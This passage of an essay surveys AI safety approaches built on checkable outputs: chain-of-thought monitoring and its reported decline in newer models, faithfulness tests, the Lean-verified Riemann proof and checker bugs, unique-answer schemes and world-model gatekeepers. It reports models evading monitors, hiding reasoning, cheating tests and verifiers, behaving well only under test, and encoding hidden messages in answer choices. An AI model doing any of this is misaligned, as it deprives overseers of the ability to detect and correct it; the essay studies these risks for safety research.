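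Drexler also argued that general agents offer "no compelling value" over a full range of services. AI companies have not clearly agreed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the company's products as "always-on agents built to handle everything". These agents combine roles that Drexler wanted to keep apart, though they are not the self-modifying agents he had in mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his retrospective on the 2019 report, he judged that the report's model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

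### Systems meant to think like people

Drexler's approach makes plans readable but leaves open how a model arrives at them. The AI company Conjecture wanted the reasoning itself to be understandable. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set the goal of building "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", where AGI means AI with general human abilities. Conjecture thought building systems whose limits people can predict would be far simpler than giving a general AI the right goals. According to the explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* later described building AI component by component, using language models sparingly and training them for specific, predictable tasks.

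If this worked, it would come closer to understood cognition than Drexler's services do. People have long experience of how other people reason and where they go wrong, and could use it to predict how the system would behave on a new problem. But the language model that carries out each small step is still a black box, so the method limits what each step can do without explaining how the model does it. Conjecture also published few technical details, because it did not want to help competitors racing to build more powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objected that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, much as they do with a black box. It added that news of a successful new design would lead others to copy it, perhaps without the safety properties.

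MIRI (2021) tried to get readable reasoning by changing the training data. In its *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*, MIRI hypothesized that language models would be easier to understand if they learned to produce visible thoughts. For the training dataset, writers would make transcripts of a text adventure game and add the thoughts behind the story. MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of the dataset and another $1 million for anyone who showed they could produce it on a large scale. By March 2023, it had withdrawn the original $20,000 prizes and was paying $10 a step for new work. It had closed the project by the end of May 2024.

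Even with more data, a model that imitates human thoughts may learn to write convincing ones without using them to continue the story.

### Why a language model needs to write things down

AI companies soon had readable reasoning for a different reason, because they began to train reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the simplest version of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the chain of thought can contain whatever helps the model reach it. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations proposed using these chains of thought for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), they describe an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of planned misbehaviour, so that people or software can block the action or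 investigate.

Their main argument concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers and cannot go back down. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and then read it as input. A model with 100 layers can therefore pass information through at most 100 layers in a row before it writes a token. Any longer chain of reasoning has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

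Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought when a task is difficult enough, and that people can normally understand it because the models first learned from human writing. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. This habit also helps a monitor, but it is less dependable because later training could remove it. Models that were about to cheat on a test or sabotage a task have often written this in their chain of thought, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

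The argument from necessity lets researchers infer something about a black box's internal reasoning without decoding its weights. But it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The part that would reveal a harmful plan could stay inside the network, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that researchers would have to show that models cannot cause a catastrophe using only unwritten reasoning before anyone could base a full safety argument on monitoring.

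The text could also become less informative as training changes. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't specifically encourage a model to keep writing clear English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may be worse, because the model can learn to make the text look good without changing how it reaches its decisions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a score for how easy the text is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers, and advises developers not to train models on that score. New designs could also let a network reason at length without writing anything, by passing information back through its layers internally.

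### Does the text show what drives the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this precise. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the text:

*P → C → A*

In unfaithful reasoning, a shortcut from the prompt to the answer (P → A) bypasses the chain of thought. To rule out this shortcut, the chain of thought must contain everything in the prompt that matters to the answer and be enough to determine the answer. Changing the chain of thought must also change the answer.

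Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking the model the same question with and without a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B when the hint is added, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it.

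Researchers can also alter a model's written steps and see whether its answer changes. Early results suggested that larger models relied less on what they had written. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) later reported that size was not the main factor. Models relied on the text more when the problem required more computation and when they had been trained to reason. This supports Korbak and colleagues' view that written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it. On easier questions, much of the text may play no part in reaching the answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found models that kept writing long after settling on an answer.

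*Position* (2026) describes a way to test the reasons stated in a chain of thought. If the text gives a low income as the decisive reason for refusing a loan, researchers can raise the income in the prompt and see whether the decision changes as the text implies. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps. It compares the earlier steps that a step appears to follow from with the ones the model used to produce it. If step five reads as a consequence of step four, but the model would have written it after seeing only step one, the text is an inaccurate account of the reasoning, even if every step is correct.

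*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* recounts how Anthropic's researchers found such a mismatch by tracing the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model made up plausible steps to support a given answer, which was visible in the traces but not in the model's text.

No single test detects every kind of unfaithful reasoning, so Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend a set of tests in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a comprehensive set.

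Even perfect scores on all these tests would not mean that we understand the model's cognition. A chain of thought is a record of one run, and it does not explain the network that produced each token. A monitor may learn from it what the model is planning now, but not what it would plan under different conditions. The text also differs from a sorting program's certificate, because it is good evidence of the model's intentions only if it reflects the reasoning the model actually used.

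### What monitors could still read in 2026

A monitor can be useful without a complete account of a model's reasoning, as long as it sees enough to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only the outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. It also found that developers could replace a large model with an equally capable smaller one that has a longer chain of thought, which would be easier to monitor but cost more to run.

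The Hugging Face incident showed the practical value of these texts. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that it would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier ones. A set of more than 13,000 tasks tests whether a model can change how it writes its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI wants a low score, because a model with little control over that text is less able to mislead a monitor. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for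 Astra. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

This does not show that Astra behaves worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in its reasoning. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. However, fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour if monitors are also missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI says that readers should weigh its alignment results together with the limits of its monitoring, and that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

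The decline has continued. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is even better at evading monitors in some tests. Google DeepMind also called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. At best, a monitor's record supports a bound on its failure rate, and that bound may not hold for the next model or for one that is trying to avoid detection.

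Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that OpenAI researchers had linked the decline to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. Press reports said that Astra passes information repeatedly through the same layers, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. If the reports are right, the argument from necessity applies to fewer of Astra's tasks, for the reason Korbak and colleagues gave a year earlier.

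Commercial pressure is as much a problem here as for Drexler's services. Davies and Bearman point out that most developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to commit to it without knowing that its competitors will too. They suggest that developers publish measures of how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much misbehaviour monitors miss, and how much the chain of thought helps monitors. They also suggest giving qualified outsiders access to the raw text and to relevant details of the model's design. Each of these items has a precedent at one or more of the three companies, but none of the companies provides the full set.

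Disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI published its findings about Astra, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper, and TNW (2026) reported that the dispute over Astra had put him at odds with some of his co-authors. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability", and he feared that confused reporting could start one. At Astra's launch he promised that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell below "a certain level".

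## AI-written proofs accepted by a proof checker

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought becomes less useful as the text becomes less informative. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it checks only the finished proof, not how the model found it. In November 2026, mathematicians relied on proof checkers to accept an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that not even the mathematician who released it fully understood. Years earlier, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same hypothesis as an example of what a safely confined AI could prove, and argued that such an AI would be useless.

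### An AI that may only prove theorems

Yudkowsky presented his imagined system, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, in a dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob doubts that this is safe, so Alice keeps adding restrictions. She seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about humans. Bob replies that it could learn a lot from its own code. Alice then limits its output to a few bits, enough to indicate which of two policies is better for the world. Bob still objects, because an AI with the wrong goals could use that answer to steer events.

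In Alice's final design, the AI gives no advice and only tries to prove a theorem that people chose in advance. It works from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The proof goes to a verifier, which outputs 1 or 0 and is then melted with thermite. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but complains that the AI is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, Bob asks how that would save the world.

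If the verifier is sound, an output of 1 means that the theorem has a proof, whatever the AI's motives. People would have to treat a 0 as no information, since the AI may have failed to find a proof or chosen to withhold one. The box stops the AI from communicating anything beyond the 1 or 0.

Bob objects that MIRI's researchers rarely have an exact theorem that lacks only a proof, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead. Alice could let the AI suggest theorems as well, but that would give it a lot of room to influence how people design later AI systems. Bob fears that it would hide a trap in a framework that came with a valid proof.

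### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

*ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …*

The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how much the number of primes below a given size differs from its average trend, so the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on that difference.

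On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to October 6 and the breakthrough, which combined several mathematical methods, to November 15. Alpöge chose the direction, but in a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude proposed estimating a sum of length X by chaining a construction called a theta lift √X times. Alpöge expected that line alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

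Alpöge released his proof as 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files rather than as a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. Lean translates the code into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks every inference. In Lean's logic, a proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts, and the kernel confirms that the result has the right form. The kernel checks the far more elaborate steps in Alpöge's proof in the same mechanical way.

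### What the verifiers checked

A Lean file can compile without errors and still prove the wrong theorem or rest on an unproved assumption, so the volunteers who maintain Lean's main library, Mathlib, joined other Lean users to examine the proof in several ways. The next day, they issued a joint declaration certifying both the statement of the hypothesis and its proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the declaration in full.

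Alpöge had not written the statement himself. Mathlib already contained one, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on the project that produced it. In ordinary notation, it is the claim that for every complex number s:

*If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

Small changes to the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could make it false or trivial. Without the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on, it would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has a value even at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. If the statement covered only the region where the infinite sum for ζ converges, it would be trivially true, because ζ has no zeros there. A checker would accept a valid proof of that version, even though the proof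 would be worthless. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version to rule out such mistakes.

The verifiers also had to check that Alpöge's library proved this theorem. In a library of 175,187 files, a theorem could easily have the right name but different content. They wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, both of which found an exact match.

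Another danger is that Lean files can run programs while Lean processes them. Mathematicians use these programs to create convenient notation and automate routine steps. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that a file can also use them to change what later lines mean, including the command that introduces a theorem. The verifiers therefore worked from an export, a file that lists the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data and contains no programs to run. Dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same export.

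Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his checks. As unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports, he confirmed that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An unproved step would have appeared as an extra axiom or as an extra condition in a theorem. He then ran checkers that others had written independently of Lean's kernel. According to Head Topics, nanoda accepted the complete proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, passed every file, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. He also checked that the result could be used to prove other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This would probably have failed if Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis had been too weak.

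Some complete re-runs were still in progress on November 22, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes, but none of the finished checks had found an error. The certified theorems also cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. They do not cover every wider version of the hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

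### What took the place of understanding

Mathematicians normally accept a difficult proof after experts have read it and followed the argument. Nobody could read and follow this proof in a day, or perhaps at all. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. He also acknowledged that the proof uses methods from outside his field that he did not understand well.

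Expert readers of a proof check that each step follows from earlier ones, that the argument has no gaps, and that its conclusion is the theorem they wanted. In November, programs made the first two checks, and people made the third by reading a statement of a few lines and the definitions behind it. This did not require Claude or Alpöge to be honest or reliable, because people relied on the statement and the checkers instead of trusting whoever wrote the proof.

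People who read a proof also learn why the theorem is true, which they can't learn from a checker's approval. Alpöge expects his method to extend to a still more general form of the hypothesis and the argument to become much shorter. Neither follows from the checks, which apply only to the theorems he submitted. Someone who understood the proof could judge how far its ideas extend without waiting for a checker to accept the next formal proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation to help other mathematicians follow the methods.

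Another manuscript shows how long it can take to check an attempted proof by understanding it. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a different attempt without AI, more than 900 pages long, and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that they were still working through it in late November, and thezvi adds that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready. The manuscript is written for human readers, but nobody yet knows whether it contains a proof. Mathematicians could be confident in Alpöge's code within a day, even though it was too long for anyone to read.

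### What someone still has to trust

Understanding AI wrote that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that developers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But as with the critics in Drexler's factory, the chance of a joint failure is small only if the failures are independent.

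Proof checkers do not always fail independently. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, another checker. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the kernel did not check part of a certain kind of nested definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version had an unrelated bug. The false proof passed both checkers because the part the kernel left unchecked contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

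Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report. In the release notes (Lean, 2026), they warned that the bug worked even against the tool that compares a proof with a trusted statement, and urged anyone who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda too. The Riemann proof passed the corrected programs and several others, so the episode does not cast doubt on it. But it shows that adding checkers helps less against a generator that can search for a proof that exploits the bugs in all of them.

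For that reason, the most valuable checkers in November were con-leche and a relative of it called con-ron. Each has a formal guarantee that anything it accepts is valid, provided that set theory is sound. Some such condition is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second theorem, which also limited MIRI's agents, Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that it is consistent has to assume something outside it. Mathematicians have used set theory for a century without finding a contradiction, and finding one would cast doubt on far more than one theorem.

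Even a verified checker depends on the system that runs it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a version of zlib, a common data-compression library, that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The test attacked the library with a stream of unusual inputs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the result: 105 million runs found no memory errors in the library's own code but exposed two bugs outside the area that the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need to run. The proofs were correct, but the developers had assumed that the runtime was too.

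A bug outside the kernel can even make nonsense look like a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying blue ticks beside a few meaningless lines because of a bug in a function that cuts up strings. This is a good reason to use separate checkers on an inert export rather than rely on what Lean displays.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tried to find out how small the trusted base can become. He worked with solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Security analysts rely on them for answers such as "no attack path exists", which nobody can confirm by looking. Suppose that x and y can each be true or false, and that a solver reports that these four conditions contradict each other:

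1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Its certificate needs only two more steps. Step 5 is that x must be true, because if it were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 is the contradiction that follows: since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and then condition 4 fails. Each step lists the earlier lines it uses, so the checker never has to search, which keeps the checker simple enough to verify.

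AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of Philipp's checkers and the proofs that the checkers are sound. Humans reviewed only the specifications, not the code or the proofs. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers in his main test. The project also exposed errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, so some answers people had trusted were wrong.

Philipp's list of what he still has to trust includes the kernel of another proof system (Isabelle), several compilers, the parsers that read input files and the few lines of code that print the verdict. The printing code matters because an early version of one checker could have its two endings swapped and still pass verification, even though it then printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. A faulty parser can also undermine a sound checker. In one parser, the agents' own tests missed 15 of 18 deliberate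 errors, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

A valid certificate can also be for the wrong problem. One solver ignored commands that withdrew some of the problem's conditions, found a contradiction among conditions that no longer applied and supplied a valid proof of it. Philipp's basic checker accepted the proof because it was valid, even though it was for a different problem from the one posed. His later checkers read the original problem themselves and check that the certificate applies to it.

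The same danger exists when people decide what should be proved. Philipp considers specifications the most important part of what remains, and writes that "no tool can check them". One specification for his system took six independent reviews to settle. Four found serious faults, although the agents' own software had reported complete success each time. The reviewers were all AI models from the same family, so he could not count on them to make different mistakes.

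By this standard, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is about as trustworthy as a specification can be. Mathematicians have studied the problem for 167 years and know many equivalent versions. Other people had also written the formal statement before Alpöge and Claude began. A newer theorem about newly defined objects would have none of these advantages. Max and Thomas recommend treating new formal definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

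They have bet $256 on whether, by September 2027, a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result will pass the standard comparison tool and then take experts at least 48 hours to expose. Max thinks one will, because companies train models on Lean by rewarding accepted proofs, and this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. As an example, Philipp mentions a model that learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting a false assumption. Thomas expects the experts to win, because every such proof has to pass through the inert export, which they can examine without running the author's code. But he worries about a small trick hidden in an enormous file. Verified checkers are the best answer to this, since they don't depend on anyone noticing the trick.

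### Whether a checkable output can matter

Bob's complaint that people seldom know which theorem they want applies to much of research, but less to software. A power company knows that it wants a control program that outsiders cannot hijack, and much of that requirement can be stated formally. Philipp's work is meant for cryptographic libraries and network protocols, which have similar requirements. Max and Thomas describe a wider effort to rewrite important software with proofs of security, driven by fear of AI systems that can break into almost anything. More secure software would be a benefit of checkable AI output, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, which Yudkowsky requires a pivotal act to do.

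In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that if a powerful AI's output could save the world, humans could not check it before using it. He reasoned that such an output has its effects through the real world, which people only partly understand. An AI smarter than its users will have considered possibilities they have not, so they cannot tell from a plan whether its consequences will be good.

Paul Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, evaluating work is much easier than producing it, so people could use AI to advance safety research and judge the results. He also rejected the idea that everything must depend on a single decisive act. If many modest contributions can reduce the danger, an output can be valuable without saving the world by itself.

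The Riemann proof is a striking example of Christiano's point that evaluation is easier than generation. After mathematicians had failed for 167 years, Claude and Alpöge found a proof in about six weeks, and con-leche checked it in three minutes. But that check depended on years of earlier work on Lean and Mathlib, and on a question that was already exact. A proposal for making AI safe doesn't come with an exact question, so its readers have to judge whether its assumptions fit real systems and whether it overlooks something important. Philipp's reviews show how often work that passes its own tests turns out to be wrong, and he concludes that AI agents "produce plausible evidence for incorrect work". Evaluation may still be easier than generation in such cases, but for safety it also has to be reliable when the author is more capable than the reader and may be trying to mislead.

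Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about what proof checkers can do for mathematics, and neither's case depends on it. They disagree about how much of the useful work outside mathematics can be turned into something like mathematics or judged well enough by people. On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky's claim is too sweeping, since nobody has shown that every helpful output must be uncheckable, and Christiano's is too general to support a guarantee.

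Yudkowsky raised a different concern about the Riemann proof. He wrote that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. A theorem can be safe to use even if the ability that produced it is dangerous. Anthropic did not keep Claude in a box on the Moon, and people will read its proof for ideas instead of destroying it after a single bit of output. The checkers verify only the theorem, so they provide no assurance about what Claude does elsewhere. *Understanding AI* also considers the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

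### Answers that leave the AI no choice

An AI can exert influence even through a correct output. If a question has 1,024 acceptable answers, the AI's choice among them can carry a hidden message of 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A long program or proof has so many acceptable versions that the choice of one could encode a whole book. The AI could also choose the version that best suits some aim of its own.

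David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposes to close this channel by accepting only answers that are provably unique. The system must show that its answer y meets the specification S for the question x, and also that no other answer does:

*S(x, y), and for every z, if S(x, z) then z = y.*

The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, which is 53, is a simple example. A checker can confirm that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The question has only one correct answer, so a hostile system and a helpful one would have to return the same number. The system can choose only whether to answer and, unless the operators release answers at a fixed time, when to answer.

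More than one proof can support the same answer, so a separate machine has to check the proof and pass on only the answer. Many practical questions need more work to fit the rule. A delivery company may have thousands of equally cheap routes, but the lowest possible cost is a single number. The company can also get a single route if it adds a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. The system then has to prove that no route is cheaper and that no equally cheap route comes earlier, which may be much harder than finding a good route. Philipp's certificates that a solver's answer is optimal are a step towards such proofs.

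Dalrymple estimates that tasks with unique answers produce 5 to 12% of GDP. If he is right, Bob's claim that a system limited to these tasks would be useless is far too strong, because even 5% would make the system one of the most valuable products ever sold. But a share of GDP measures what people pay for now, not whether any of these tasks would protect the world from other people's AI. A question with only one answer may also be dangerous, such as how to build a weapon.

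Interactive proofs could also extend checking to answers that have no short certificate. The checker asks the system a series of questions that the system cannot predict, instead of reading a finished proof. If a system defending a false answer has at most an even chance of passing each round, whatever happened in the earlier ones, its chance of passing 40 rounds is at most 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. In 1990 Lance Fortnow and three colleagues showed how a modest computer can use this kind of questioning to check a claim such as "no 300 of these users are all friends with one another", for which nobody knows a short written proof.

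Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues proposed in 2024 to train AI models to take part in such exchanges, giving an answer and then proving it to a checker. They demonstrated this with a small model that computes greatest common divisors. As with the sorting checker, only the checker protects against wrong answers, and training only makes the model succeed more often. The checker's random choices leave a small chance of error, which people can reduce by adding rounds.

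The checker still needs a formal claim to check. Mathematics already has the definitions needed to state that two numbers have no common divisor larger than a given one, but to state formally that a plan will not damage the power grid, somebody first has to describe how the grid behaves.

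## A gatekeeper that checks plans against a model of the world

A greatest common divisor is right or wrong whatever happens outside the computer, but a plan for a power grid is safe only if the grid responds as expected. To check such a plan, a computer needs a world model, a description of how actions affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the most powerful AI systems should act only after this kind of check. Its seventeen authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. A British research agency funded a large programme to try Dalrymple's version of the idea. By 2026 the programme had changed direction, and Dalrymple had left it and put much of his trust in other approaches.

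### The three parts of the guarantee

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and his co-authors want AI developers to state the risks of their systems in similar figures. They doubt that testing can supply such figures for the most capable systems, because the world will change after the tests and because a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

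The design has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes, with a proof or something close to one, that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can remain a black box. The verifier has to assess an output's consequences, whereas a sorting checker only has to compare an output with an input.

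Each part can be weak or strong. The weakest kind of world model is a trained simulator that nobody understands. A stronger kind uses cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, and an even stronger kind comes with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics. The paper ranks verifiers on eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and counts only the top three as strong. A single system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a rougher one of the society around it.

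A world model can be correct without predicting exactly what will happen. Nora Ammann, another co-author, gives an example in her reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that says only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct as long as the temperature stays below 50. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen, along with some things that could not. The model can also combine two kinds of uncertainty. People can give an event a probability if they know the odds, and otherwise just list the possibilities. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every possibility on the list.

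### One plan for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple's original thesis for the British programme, suggests balancing an electricity grid as one of the first uses. Suppose an AI nobody trusts has to decide which power stations and batteries will supply a region over the next hour.

Engineers first write the world model, with AI systems helping them draft it. They describe how much each power line heats up at a given current, how quickly each power station can raise its output and how often stations fail. They have reliable probabilities for station failures but perhaps none for how many people will charge their cars at once, so they enter a range for that number. Other experts audit the model.

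The engineers also need a specification. Dalrymple's thesis suggests limiting the harm that the AI causes, so that it does not get the blame for a blackout that would have happened anyway:

*P(harm if the plan runs, but none if the AI does nothing) ≤ 1/1,000,000*

"Harm" has to be defined in the model's terms, for example as a power line above its safe temperature or a hospital without electricity. The inequality has to hold for every combination of values in the engineers' ranges.

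The AI now proposes a schedule and supplies a certificate. One kind on Dalrymple's list is a supermartingale, which assigns a danger score to every state the grid could be in. The score is never negative, starts the hour at 1 and is at least a million in any harmful state. Under the proposed schedule, the average score after each step must be no higher than the score before it. If a score with these properties exists, the grid has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a harmful state during the hour. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding £1 million. A higher chance would make the gambler's average result better than the £1 stake.

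Finding such a score for thousands of connected lines may be extremely hard, and the AI might have to train a neural network to represent it. The verifier only has to confirm that the score meets the conditions, which is far easier but may still take a lot of computing for a large system. The verifier acts as a gatekeeper, a component that allows or blocks another system's proposed actions. If any condition fails, it blocks the schedule, and the existing controller keeps running the grid while the AI tries again.

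If the schedule passes, it takes effect, and a monitor starts comparing measurements from the grid with the model. If a line gets hotter than the model allows for the current it carries, something in the model must be wrong, and the certificate no longer justifies continuing with the schedule. A simpler backup controller then takes over, because switching everything off would cause the blackout that the engineers want to prevent. The backup might keep more spare generators running, which costs more.

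A backup can also make the original proof easier. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which nobody has to prove that the ambitious controller will be safe for the whole hour. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks whether the backup could still bring the grid back to safety from there. If not, the backup takes over while it can still restore safety. The engineers still have to prove that the backup is safe, but it is simple enough to make this realistic.

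Anyone relying on the gatekeeper has to trust the world model, the specification, the verifier, the sensors and the backup, but not the AI's motives.

### One in a million, if the model is right

The certificate's figure is a fact about the model, and the grid may differ from the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers have left out something decisive, such as a fault that makes protective switches fail together in extreme heat, and that harm is certain if they have. The most that anyone can then say about the real grid is:

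*P(harm) ≤ 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001*

The limit on the total risk is about 1%, ten thousand times the certified figure of one in a million. A better proof that tightened the certificate to one in a billion would lower the total by only about one part in ten thousand, while halving the chance of a decisive omission would cut it almost in half. If the omission led to harm only one time in ten, the total would still be a thousand times the certified figure.

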